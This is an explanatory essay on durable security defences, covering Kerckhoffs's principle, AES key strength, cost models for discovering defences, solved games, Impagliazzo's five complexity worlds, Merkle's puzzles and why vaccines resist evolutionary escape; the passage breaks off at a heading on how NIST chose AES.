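# Defences that are hard to find and hard to break once found

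## What the advantage is and how to measure it

In computer security, a durable solution is a defence that takes a lot of work to discover, takes little work to reuse, and is not worth breaking for any known attacker, even when its design is public. The standard example is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a method of scrambling data with a secret key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the full algorithm in 2001 and says it now protects classified files, bank transfers and social media apps. When NIST (2023) reissued the document, it tidied the definitions and typesetting but did not change the algorithm.

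Few defences last like that. Most security work is repair, and the value of a durable solution is easiest to see against that background.

### The ordinary cycle

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do something it should not. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses the flaw, and a patch is a software change that removes the flaw. Usually, somebody finds a vulnerability, the maker writes a patch, users eventually install it, and somebody finds another vulnerability. The patch gap is the time between when a patch is released and when it is installed. During that time, an attacker can read the patch, work out what it repairs, and attack machines that still lack it. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers find before the maker knows of it, so called because the maker has had no days to prepare.

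Calling a system secure means little without a threat model, a stated list of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Whether a flaw matters also depends on the threat model. For example, a login password stops a curious colleague but does little against someone who can take out an unencrypted disk and read it in another machine.

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag in security, defines it as the comparative investment each side needs to win. In ordinary software the attacker starts with an advantage, because one unfixed flaw is enough for an attack, while the defender has to find them all. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) collects the other usual reasons for expecting attackers to win. Repairs cost more than attacks and take longer to reach the machines that need them,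 especially in hospitals. An attacker can also fail many times and try again, while the defender has to keep the service running throughout.

These reasons are weaker than they sound. The same paper reports contests in which AI agents attacked each other's servers while defending their own. Once the scoring counted only defences that kept the service available, the difference between the rates of successful defence and successful break-in was no longer statistically significant. This was one artificial setting, and failing to find a gap there doesn't prove that none exists. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* recounts, that extra investment by both sides helps attackers while total investment is low and helps defenders once it is high. The intuition is that attackers can easily find flaws the defender missed in a barely examined system, but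 most of the flaws they find in a thoroughly examined one have already been fixed. More investment therefore favours defenders only if the supply of flaws runs down and companies actually spend the money.

So patching can go well or badly for the defender. Either way, the defender keeps paying.

### Two costs and four conditions

Two quantities separate a durable solution from a good patch. The discovery cost is what defenders spend, once, to find and check a defence. The breaking cost is what an attacker who knows the design must spend to defeat it. A defence counts as durable when it meets four conditions:

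1. Defenders find it once, and do not have to redesign it after each new attack.
2. It stays safe when its design is public.
3. It is cheap to copy and cheap to run.
4. Breaking it costs more than any target is worth.

Most of this is old. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire* in a French military journal and gave six requirements for a military cipher. They applied to a system that commanders would use to correspond for an unlimited time, not to codes for a brief exchange between a few people. The system must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. It must not depend on its own secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. Correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. The system must suit the telegraph, one person must be able to carry and operate it, and it must be easy to use.

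The requirement that the system survive capture became known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Kerckhoffs used "secret" to mean the tables, codebooks and machines, and expressly excluded the key. He argued that if many officers hold the apparatus, one of them may lose his copy in any engagement, so the secret will eventually get out even if nobody commits treason. Losing a key does less harm because the correspondents can choose another. Fabien Petitcolas, who put the article online, adds that designers must treat the method as public while they create it, but they don't have to publish it.

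*Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) makes a serious case against the principle. Pavlovic argues that cryptographers assume the enemy already has any attack that exists. In reality somebody has to invent the attack, which can be hard even when running it is quick. A child-proof lock has no key and works because the toddler does not understand the mechanism. But another of his examples shows how obscurity can fail over time. Every encrypted DVD carried the key needed to play it, hidden by a scheme its makers hoped nobody would work out, but people did. Pavlovic grants that reverse-engineering a design is usually far easier than finding a well-chosen key.

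His distinction between inventing an attack and running it makes the fourth condition more exact. Suppose an attack costs *F* to invent and *R* to run against each target, and there are *n* targets worth *V* apiece. The attack is a waste of money as long as

*F* + *nR* > *nV*.

For a typical software exploit, *F* may be large but *R* is close to zero, so the attack becomes profitable once enough people use the same program. Trying every key of a cipher has a low *F* and a high *R*, because the attacker has nothing to invent but must repeat the full search for each target. A defence is worth finding because it can be copied at little cost, but copying also increases the total value an attacker can gain by breaking it. Only a high *R* protects users however many there are, which is why the condition compares the breaking cost with the value of each target. A mathematical shortcut against the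 cipher would put it in the same position as the exploit, with a high *F* and a low *R*.

Kerckhoffs addressed a version of this problem when he answered officers who held that a cipher need only resist for three or four hours, because orders in the field soon go out of date. He replied that a besieged commander's report to the relieving army stays valuable for longer, and that an enemy who has broken one dispatch can immediately read every later one sent under the same key. He thought changing keys often would help, but that no one should count on it through a long campaign.

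### What a one-off search is worth

Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that finding a durable solution costs $10 million and that each round of finding and patching flaws costs $200,000. The durable solution breaks even once it has replaced 50 rounds. At ten rounds a year, that takes five years, after which it saves $2 million a year.

Several things move the answer:

- The search may fail. If it has one chance in four of success, the expected break-even point is 200 rounds.
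- The defence may cost something to run. If it uses up $50,000 in the time one round of patching would have taken, the saving per round falls to $150,000 and break-even moves to 67 rounds. If it costs more to run than patching does, it never breaks even on these terms.
- Others may share it. Fifty organisations that would each have paid for their own patching recover the original $10 million in a single round.

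With *D* for the discovery cost, *q* for the chance of success, *k* for the number of organisations, *p* for the cost of a round of patching and *c* for the running cost over the same period, the number of rounds needed is

*n* = *D* / (*k* × *q* × (*p* − *c*)).

With all three changes made at once, *n* is a little over five. Sharing has the largest effect, which is the main reason to expect governments or industry bodies to pay for such searches when single firms would not. The model leaves out the damage attackers do between rounds, and counting it would strengthen the case for the search. The model also assumes that the defence holds until break-even, which makes the search look better and is harder to justify than the omission.

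AES gives a real discovery cost to compare with the invented one. *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996‐2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018) is a study of the programme done under a contract with NIST. A passage from it, reproduced by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2019), puts NIST's costs at $127 million in present value as of 2017 and the benefits to the economy at about $251 billion, a ratio of 1,976 to 1. The study's most conservative ratio, which NIST also reports, was 29 to 1. The gap between these ratios leaves the size of the benefit very uncertain, and NIST was paying for a study of its own programme. The cost estimate is firmer, though it covers only NIST's spending and not the labour of outside cryptographers. At the model's $200,000 a round, $127 million would pay for 635 rounds of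 patching, or one round each for 635 organisations.

### Where the imbalance comes from

*Radical Asymmetry*, an introductory essay on the forum of the security company OpenZeppelin, explains why people reach their bank accounts from $100 laptops when nobody would keep $10,000 in a $100 safe. The explanation begins with a combination lock. Three digits give 1,000 combinations. Each further digit takes the owner about a second to enter and multiplies the thief's work by ten, so at one try a second it takes more than 300 years to try every combination of a ten-digit lock. A million computers, each trying a trillion combinations a second, would get through a 20-digit lock in under two minutes but would need over 300 trillion years for a 40-digit one.

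AES keys work in the same way, with binary digits (bits) in place of decimal ones. The algorithm encrypts a block of 128 bits in a series of rounds, each of which scrambles the block and combines it with material derived from the key. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* specifies 10 rounds for a 128-bit key and 14 for a 256-bit key. A defender who moves to the longer key therefore runs 40% more rounds, while an attacker who tries every key has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) times as many to try.

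| | Rounds | Possible keys | Years to try them all at 10¹⁸ a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| AES-192 | 12 | 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ | 2.0 × 10³² |
| AES-256 | 14 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁵¹ |

On average, the attacker finds the key after trying half of the possible keys, which halves the figures in the last column but does not change the conclusion. Even hardware a billion times faster would need about 11,000 years to try every AES-128 key.

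Each digit multiplies the attacker's work because a wrong guess doesn't reveal which digits were right. If the ten-digit lock clicked at each correct digit, a thief could find the digits one at a time and open it in at most 100 tries instead of ten billion. Ordinary defences behave like the clicking lock. A company may use a firewall, an intrusion detector and user permissions, but *Radical Asymmetry* points out that an attacker can overcome each of them separately. Each layer therefore adds to the attacker's work rather than multiplying it, so ten layers that each cost $10,000 to defeat cost $100,000 together. The layers may still be worth having.

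Exhaustive search gives only an upper limit on the work needed to break a cipher, because someone might find a cleverer attack. No proof rules this out for practical ciphers. The one-time pad has such a proof, but it needs a random key as long as the message, so it fails the test of being easy to use. People trust AES because capable people have tried and failed to find a good shortcut, so how NIST chose and tested it matters as much as the calculation of how long exhaustive search would take. An attacker can also get around the cipher, for example by filming the owner entering the password.

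In June 2026, Schneier generalised the contrast in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*. He wrote that adding one bit to a cryptographic key slightly increases the defender's work but doubles the attacker's, an imbalance that defenders have exploited for many years. (He roughly estimates that doubling the key length at most doubles the defender's work; in AES, it adds far fewer rounds than doubling would.) He described the rest of computer security as a fast arms race in which the advantage can switch sides overnight and switch back the next night. He now considers AI superhuman at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, expects it to be similarly good at writing patches, and does not claim to know which side will come out ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes the outcome as uncertain, because an AI system that helps an attacker discover a flaw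 can also help a defender find and patch it first.

### Hard to find is not the same as hard to break

A defence that took a lot of effort to work out is not necessarily hard to defeat, and a problem about placing sensors shows why. In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled a site as a network of corridors. The defender has a limited budget of sensors to place in them, and the attacker picks a route to something valuable.

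Checking any proposed layout is quick. Lin and colleagues convert each corridor's chance of missing an intruder into a length, so that the attacker's best route becomes the shortest path. A standard route-finding algorithm computes this path in little more time than it takes to read the map. They also prove that finding the best layout is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every case as the network grows, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. This holds even when every sensor is perfect and the only restriction is how many the defender may use.

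Ciphers also rely on a gap between an easy direction and a hard one, but there the attacker has the hard direction. Here the defender has it. An attacker who has seen the finished layout runs the route-finder and walks round the sensors. The discovery cost is high, at least in the worst case, and the breaking cost is next to nothing. (In practice the discovery cost may not be so high either. A search method that Lin and colleagues designed came within 3.64% of the best layout on average, on networks small enough for them to check every possibility.)

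Their smallest example has two routes to two targets and one sensor. If the attacker arrives unseen, he gains 3 and the defender loses 1. If the sensor catches him, he loses 1 and the defender gains 1. When the sensor is on the first route, the attacker takes the second. The defender would then rather move the sensor to the second route, but that would make the attacker prefer the first, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

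Tossing a coin each time to decide where the sensor goes raises the defender's average result from −1 to 0. The attacker may know about the coin, as long as he can't see how it landed. This is Kerckhoffs's arrangement, a public method with a secret setting. The attacker still goes for both targets and gains 2 on average, because the secret is a one-bit key, which leaves him right half the time.

### When both sides only react

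*No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping–Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (Bagunu, 2026) uses programs that learn to simulate the kind of two-player chase that the sensor game describes in theory. BB84 is a protocol in which two parties agree on a secret key by sending single quantum particles. Intercepting the particles disturbs some of them and raises the error rate, and the parties normally abandon the key when errors reach about 11%. An eavesdropper can try to stay below that rate by intercepting only occasionally.

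In the simulation, an eavesdropper program learned when to intercept, and a detector program learned where to set its alarm threshold, between 8% and 12%. In each round, the detector trained for 10,000 episodes against a frozen eavesdropper, then a fresh eavesdropper trained for another 10,000 against the new detector, now frozen. Bagunu recorded how often the detector caught the fresh eavesdropper. If the contest had been settling, this detection rate would have steadied, but it did not in the five configurations that ran for twenty rounds. Its standard deviation across the last ten rounds was between 16 and 31 percentage points, about the same as across the first ten.

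It is unclear how much this proves about arms races. When Bagunu trained several eavesdroppers against one unchanged detector, the results varied by 8 to 39 points, so much of the swing comes from randomness in training rather than from each side adapting to the other. The learners were also very simple, the detector had only one setting to adjust, and Bagunu tested only one turn-taking schedule experimentally. The two sides do seem to adapt to each other at the middle level of background noise, where a good round for the detector came before a bad one more often than chance would predict. At the lowest noise level, which Bagunu treats as the realistic case for working equipment, 10 of 15 shorter runs settled, generally with the eavesdropper escaping. The detector caught fresh eavesdroppers at that level only 15.3% of the time on average.

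Bagunu's more useful conclusion is that no single round of testing can certify a defence based on a detector. A detector that catches today's best eavesdropper has beaten an opponent trained against the previous detector, and the next opponent will train against this one. Bagunu also concludes that a more elaborate detector would probably have the same problem as long as it only reacts to a signal both sides can see. This second claim rests on argument rather than experiment, but the sensor game supports it.

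As long as errors stay below the threshold, BB84's security proofs let the two parties assume that an eavesdropper listened, and shorten the key until anything she could have learned is useless to her. This is better than improving the method of detection, because the parties don't need to catch her.

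## Judging whether such a defence can exist for a given problem

Before searching for a defence, a defender needs some reason to think that a durable one exists. The best reason is a proof that no attacker can succeed, however much computing power they have. Without a proof, the defender may still be able to check every move an attacker could make. Failing that, a successful attack may require solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The weakest reason is a long record of failed attacks. The weaker reasons apply to far more problems, so defenders mostly have to rely on them.

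### Secrecy that no amount of computing can break

The one-time pad is the standard example of a defence proven to hold against every attacker. Suppose a commander wants to send the order HOLD and shares a key of four random letters, KFZQ, with the recipient. The commander numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, starting again from 0 after 25, which gives RTKT. The recipient subtracts the key in the same way to recover HOLD.

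Someone who intercepts RTKT can try all 456,976 four-letter keys. KFZQ turns it into HOLD, MIGP turns it into FLEE, and some key turns it into any other four letters. Because the commander chose the key at random, all the keys are equally likely, and the interceptor has no more reason to believe HOLD than before intercepting the message. A faster computer doesn't help, because it only produces the same list of possible messages sooner.

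Shannon (1945), in *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, a confidential memorandum, made this idea exact. A system has perfect secrecy if intercepting the encrypted text *E* leaves every possible message *M* exactly as probable as it was before:

P(*M* | *E*) = P(*M*).

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are messages. Every message must still be possible after a text is intercepted, so for each message some key must turn it into that text. One key cannot do this for two messages, because the recipient would not know which to read, so each message needs its own key. A sender who might send any of 2ⁿ messages needs at least 2ⁿ keys, so the key must be at least *n* bits long. A one-gigabyte video therefore needs a gigabyte of key.

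The sender also cannot reuse the key, because an attacker who learns one message can subtract it from the encrypted version and recover the key. The textbook *Cryptography* explains that users must therefore share a new key over a secure channel for every message, which has limited the pad's commercial use, although soldiers and diplomats have used it.

Shannon's memorandum also covers what happens when the key is shorter than the message. Most wrong keys turn an intercepted text into gibberish, and the longer the text, the fewer keys still give readable English. Shannon estimated that only one solution remains after about |*K*|/*D* letters, where |*K*| is the number of decimal digits in the key and *D* measures how predictable the language is (about 0.7 for English). A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, but an interceptor needs only about 30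 letters to identify the one the sender used.

By the same formula, an encrypted message of about 55 letters contains enough information to identify a 128-bit key. Only the difficulty of finding the key protects an AES message longer than a sentence or so.

### Working through every possible attack

If an attacker can do only a limited number of things, the defender can in principle check all of them. Board games are the clearest cases because the rules define every legal move.

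Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that checkers (draughts on an 8 × 8 board) ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. They also produced a strategy that never loses with either colour. Game theorists call such a game *weakly* solved, because a perfect strategy is known from the starting position. A *strongly* solved game has a known result for every position that can arise.

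Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and the team worked on it almost continuously from 1989, apart from a break between 1996 and 2001. They worked backwards from the end of the game, computing the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten. This produced results for 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes. They also searched forwards from the start until each line of play reached a position whose result they already knew. The forward search took roughly 10¹⁴ steps, or one for every five million positions in the game.

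A proof that one player cannot lose has to cover every move the opponent might make, but it needs only one good answer to each, so it can skip most of the possible games. With 8 choices a turn and 10 turns, there are about a billion ways to play. In the best case, the proof has to cover only about the square root of that number, or 33,000. This helps defenders in general, because they have to cover all of the attacker's options but need only one response to each.

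This also looks like a durable solution because it took far longer to find than it takes to use. The discovery took 18 years, though the computation got faster as computers improved. Databases that had taken seven years to compute by 1996 took a month in 2001. The stored proof holds about ten million positions, and when somebody asks about a line that goes beyond them, the program works out the rest in about two minutes.

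Poker is harder because players cannot see each other's cards. A player who always bets the same way with the same hand reveals that hand, so a good strategy has to be random, like the coin toss that decided where the sensor went. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of their 2015 article, deals with two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. This game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points.

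The program, Cepheus, learned by playing against itself. At every decision point it kept a running total of its regret for each option, meaning how much more that option would have earned than what it did. It then chose among the options with positive regret, with probability proportional to that regret. It made 1,579 passes through the whole game on 4,800 processor cores, which took 68.5 days, or 900 years of work for a single core.

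Cepheus carried its regrets forward from one pass to the next, whereas Bagunu's eavesdropper and detector trained only against the latest opponent. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, if a method keeps regret low enough, the average of its strategies is mathematically guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone. But Bowling and colleagues kept the final strategy rather than the average because it was harder to beat, and then measured how good it was.

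The measure is *exploitability*. If *v* is what a player can expect from a game under perfect play, and *w* is what a given strategy earns on average against the opponent who does best against it, then

exploitability = *v* − *w*.

A perfect strategy scores zero. The definition assumes an opponent who knows the strategy completely but not the outcomes of its random choices, which is Kerckhoffs's assumption again. Cepheus scored 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per hand, so at 200 hands an hour a perfect opponent would win one big blind about every five hours.

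Bowling and colleagues argue that this is effectively zero. Someone who played the best possible counter-strategy without a mistake for 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, would play about 61 million hands and would still have roughly a one-in-20 chance of finishing behind through bad luck.

Exploitability can be high even for a program that looks strong:

| Program | Loss per hand to the best counter-strategy | Loss per hand to Cepheus |
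|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

A program's results against the opponents it happens to meet are a poor guide to how hard it is to break. The poker program Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008, yet someone who knew its strategy could have won 235 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it, whereas a professional hopes to win about 50 from a weaker player. Between 2008 and 2009, another poker program, Hyperborean, got better against Cepheus but much worse against the best possible opponent for its strategy. People later found the same problem in Go programs that beat experts but still lose to players who know their weak spot.

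Solving a game has two limits as a model for defence. First, the best strategy may still lose. In this form of poker the dealer has an advantage worth between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind a hand, and the other player can do nothing about it. In the sensor game, the attacker came out ahead even after the defender had done everything possible. Second, the solution covers only moves within the rules, so it won't help against somebody who cheats by looking at your cards.

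Most other cases are too large to solve. Chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, and Schaeffer and colleagues expected it to stay unsolved for a long time without new technology.

### Problems that seem to be hard

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs. Given *f*(*x*) for a randomly chosen *x*, nobody should be able to find *x*, or any other input with the same output, except by extreme luck. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example. A computer does it almost instantly, but nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to recover primes of several hundred digits from their product in a reasonable time.

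It is only a likely example because nobody has proved that any one-way function exists. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P.

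If P = NP, there are no one-way functions. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, a set of lecture notes (Andrews, 2011), gives the argument. An attacker who has *y* = *f*(*x*) can check any guess at *x* by computing *f*, so finding *x* is an NP problem, and if P = NP the attacker can solve it quickly. The attacker would ask whether any input starting with 0 produces *y*, use the answer to fix the first bit, and then do the same for each remaining bit. Because each bit can be confirmed separately, a 128-bit input would take 128 questions instead of up to 2¹²⁸ guesses.

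Proving that P and NP differ would show only that some problems have hard cases. A defender also needs to be able to produce hard cases on demand and know the answer to each, so the proof would not be enough to guarantee a defence.

In 1995, Impagliazzo, in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, sorted the possibilities into five worlds. Nobody knows which of them is ours.

| World | What is true there | What defenders get |
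|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | No codes at all; people can prove who they are only by physical means |
| Heuristica | Hard cases exist but are hard to find | Next to nothing |
| Pessiland | Hard cases are easy to find, but there are no one-way functions | Next to nothing |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers cannot agree on a secret in public | Digital signatures, and encryption for people who already share a key |
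| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret in public | All of that, plus private messages between strangers and, in principle, secure electronic voting |

Impagliazzo illustrates the worlds with a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young mathematician Gauss by setting him a problem he can't solve. Grouse must be able to show the class the answer afterwards. In Heuristica, he might need a week to find a problem that would take Gauss a day to solve. In Pessiland, he can easily set problems that Gauss can't solve, but he can't solve them either. A security system that worked this way would lock out its own users. In Minicrypt, Grouse can win by picking *x*, computing *f*(*x*), and asking Gauss to find an input that gives that result.

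So defenders have an advantage in only two of the five worlds. Impagliazzo thought that Cryptomania was the closest to reality, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". In 1995 every public-key system that people believed secure relied on variants of a few schemes, and fast methods for factoring whole numbers and for solving a related problem, the discrete logarithm, would have broken them all. The main evidence that no such methods existed was that two decades of intense research hadn't found any. But the same research had greatly improved the slower methods, and Impagliazzo saw no reason for the improvement to stop.

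Impagliazzo assumes, for simplicity, that if a fast algorithm exists, everybody knows it. This makes things look worse for defenders than they are. In reality we might live in Algorithmica without knowing it, and our codes would hold until somebody found the algorithm. The difficulty of inventing the attack would then be the only protection, and one discovery could break every user's codes.

### How large the advantage has to be

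A problem can give the defender an advantage that is too small. Merkle's puzzles, which Ralph Merkle proposed in 1974, are an example. They let two strangers agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper hears everything they say.

1. Alice writes a million puzzles. Each contains a random serial number and a random secret key, and she encrypts it with a weak cipher that has only a million possible keys.
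2. She sends Bob all the puzzles. Bob picks one at random and tries the weak keys until he can read it, which takes him at most a million steps.
3. Bob announces the serial number he found. Alice looks it up in her list, and now both of them have the same secret key.

Eve hears the serial number but doesn't know which puzzle it came from, so she has to open puzzles until she finds it. That could take a million puzzles at a million steps each, or 10¹² steps, though on average she needs about a quarter of that. At a million steps a second, Alice and Bob each need about a second, and Eve needs up to 11.6 days.

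That may be enough for a message that won't matter next week. For a more valuable secret, Alice and Bob have to do more work, and doubling their work only quadruples Eve's. To make Eve take 2¹²⁸ steps, the number needed to try every key of AES-128, Alice and Bob would have to take 2⁶⁴ steps each. At a billion steps a second, that would take them 585 years.

The two parties also have to send all those puzzles. *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* (2021) concludes that the scheme is probably impractical, mainly because they have to send each other so much.

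Barak and Mahmoody (2008), in *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal*, proved that no better scheme of the same type exists. They analysed an idealised setting in which everybody can use a perfectly random function, called a random oracle, but can learn about it only by asking for its value at one input at a time. If Alice and Bob ask at most *n* questions, an eavesdropper can always find their secret with a number of questions proportional to *n*². The best earlier attack, by Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich in 1989, needed about *n*⁶ questions, so a much better scheme had still been possible.

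The result rules out any better method that uses a one-way function only as a black box, putting inputs in and reading outputs. It doesn't apply to practical public-key systems, because they use the internal structure of particular problems. Many rely on *trapdoor* functions, which are hard to invert without an extra piece of information. This gives legitimate users a far larger advantage over attackers, but an attacker may learn to exploit the structure too.

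The useful way to judge a new problem is by how fast the attacker's work grows when the defender does a little more. It grows faster with Merkle's puzzles than with a layered defence, but far more slowly than with a good cipher. Whether a particular cipher is that good has to be tested.

### A record of failed attacks

Outside mathematics, a defence's track record is often the only evidence available. The best-studied comparison is between drugs and vaccines. Bacteria and viruses usually evolve resistance to a drug soon after doctors start using it, but they have rarely evolved resistance to a vaccine. Antibiotics therefore go through the same patching cycle as defences in other fields. They need a constant supply of replacements, which has been dwindling since the 1970s, according to the review *Changing Priorities in Vaccinology*.

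The measles vaccine is the usual example of one that has lasted. The virus mutates often because it copies itself inaccurately, yet vaccines derived from a strain isolated in 1954 still protect people against it.

Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, put the general pattern down to two differences:

- **Timing.** People usually get a vaccine before they are infected and a drug afterwards. The vaccine therefore meets a small number of invaders, while the drug meets a large population that has already had many chances to mutate.
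- **Number of targets.** A vaccine usually trains the immune system to attack several parts of the invader at once. Most drugs attack very few.

An invented example shows how strongly the two differences work together. Suppose that one copy in a million has a mutation that protects a given target. If a drug with one target is taken when there are ten billion copies in the body, about 10,000 of them can already resist it. To escape a vaccine with five targets, a copy needs all five mutations, which happens once in 10³⁰ copies if the mutations are independent. If only a thousand copies enter the body, the chance that any of them can escape is about 1 in 10²⁷.

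Each additional target multiplies the difficulty of evading a defence, just as each additional digit multiplies the difficulty of guessing a lock's combination. The exception is when a virus gains something by changing only one target. It can then spread and acquire the other changes one at a time, as a thief can find the digits one at a time if the lock clicks at each correct one. The review *Multidrug-Resistant Sepsis* similarly contrasts the single mutation that can defeat an antibiotic with the many that a bacterium needs to evade a vaccine. Doctors apply the same principle when they treat HIV with several drugs at once.

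The record has real exceptions. According to Kennedy and Read, where vaccine resistance has evolved, the vaccine or its use departed from the usual pattern. Several well-known failures seem to fit:

- Many countries use whooping cough vaccines that contain only a few purified proteins, and strains that no longer make one of those proteins have become common.
- Vaccines against pneumococcus, a cause of pneumonia, cover only some of its roughly 100 types, and other types have partly taken their place.
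- Influenza changes the parts that antibodies recognise so quickly that manufacturers revise the vaccine every year.

In November 2020, before any large COVID-19 vaccination campaign had begun, Kennedy and Read (2020) warned in *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials* that the virus could evolve resistance to vaccines. They proposed using samples the trials were already collecting to see which candidate vaccines the virus was most likely to escape. Later variants did partly evade the antibodies that the first vaccines produced, and manufacturers updated the vaccines.

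A record like this is weaker evidence than mathematicians' failure to solve a problem. The explanation fits the known cases, but researchers worked it out after seeing many of them. Evolution also works through random changes, keeping those that succeed, whereas a deliberate attacker can read the design and plan several steps ahead. Sixty years of measles vaccination is therefore little evidence of how the vaccine would do against someone who set out to defeat it.

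### When there is no good defence

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe approached the question from the other side. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders, with AI research as their main concern. The answer depends partly on whether publication can lead to a good defence, so they listed questions for finding out:

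- Is the weakness built into the fundamentals of the system, or would a fairly superficial change remove it?
- Can defenders detect the attack, and would detecting it be enough to stop or deter it?
- Is the attack so powerful that it would overwhelm any defence?
- If there is a solution, can somebody apply it centrally, or do many separate people have to act? How readily will they do so?

The answers to these questions are favourable for software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. But Shevlane and Dafoe were asking about something less demanding than a durable solution, since a patch only has to fix one flaw.

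Problems can lack such a defence for different reasons. One example is the master-key system used in offices and hotels, where each door has its own key and one master key opens them all. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out the master key from any ordinary key and its lock. Because the lock accepts both keys, someone with the ordinary key can test changes to it one cut at a time. Blaze saw no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, which would mean losing a useful feature and changing locks by hand all over the world.

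A drone can hit many different points on an oil plant and reach each of them by many routes, so defenders can't just block one path. When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, there was no cheap and effective defence. Nuclear weapons are powerful enough to overwhelm defences, and knowing how to build a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that HIV still had no vaccine in 2020, 37 years after its discovery. That is evidence that a vaccine is hard to find, but it falls well short of showing that none can exist. We can explain why a cheap defence is unlikely for locks and drones, whereas doubts about an HIV vaccine rest mostly on failed attempts to find one. A record of failed searches is no more conclusive than a record of failed attacks, so it should lower the estimated chance of success in the break-even formula without setting it to zero.

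The question about detection is the easiest to answer too optimistically. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a program that wrote fake news articles and could help detect them. When its developers filtered out the articles the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of the new articles. They also describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. Even a detector that worked might require someone to monitor everybody's calls, and it would flag some genuine ones. No one can patch the weakness the criminals exploited, which is that people recognise each other by voice.

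### A checklist for two problems

The checklist below combines these tests and applies them to two problems. In one, a firm wants to store backups with an outside company without letting that company read them. In the other, the owner of an oil plant wants to keep hostile drones from damaging it.

| Question | Private backups | Drones at an oil plant |
|---|---|---|
| Can the defender list what the attacker can do? | Yes: the company can copy the files, keep them for years and run any computation on them | Only roughly: new drones, routes and tactics keep appearing |
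| Does the defender have something the attacker must guess all at once? | Yes, a secret key | No: the plant is in plain view, and each flight shows the attacker what works |
| What is the reason to think the defence will hold? | Conjectured hardness, backed by years of failed attacks on good ciphers | None beyond the record of the current equipment |
| What happens to the attacker's cost when the defender spends a little more? | It doubles with each extra bit of key | It rises a little, and the attacker can choose a less protected spot |
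| Can the solution reach everyone who needs it? | Yes, as software | Slowly: every site needs its own equipment and staff |

The backup problem passes, and it requires only Minicrypt rather than Cryptomania, because the firm is both sender and recipient and never has to agree on a key with a stranger. A one-time pad would give a stronger guarantee, but the firm would need somewhere safe to store a key as large as the backup, and it could store the backup there instead. The defence only prevents the storage company from reading the files. The company can still delete them, so the firm needs a second copy elsewhere.

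The drone problem meets almost none of these criteria, so the site's owner should expect to keep paying for guards, sensors and jammers and replacing them as drones change. The owner can still make an attack less worthwhile, for example by spacing out the fuel tanks so that one hit destroys only one.

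## Choosing a cryptographic scheme and deciding when to trust it

The firm with the private backups has to pick a cipher, but it can't recognise a good one by looking at it. Anyone can design a cipher that they can't break themselves, which lecture notes from Rutgers University call Schneier's Law. Since no proof rules out a shortcut for breaking a cipher, the firm can only gain confidence in one if other people who want to break it keep failing.

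In an open competition, an agency publishes its requirements, collects designs, invites everyone to attack them, and standardises what survives. NIST has run several such competitions. The one that produced AES has worked out very well so far, but a later one for public-key schemes nearly endorsed some that turned out to be worthless.

### How NIST chose AES

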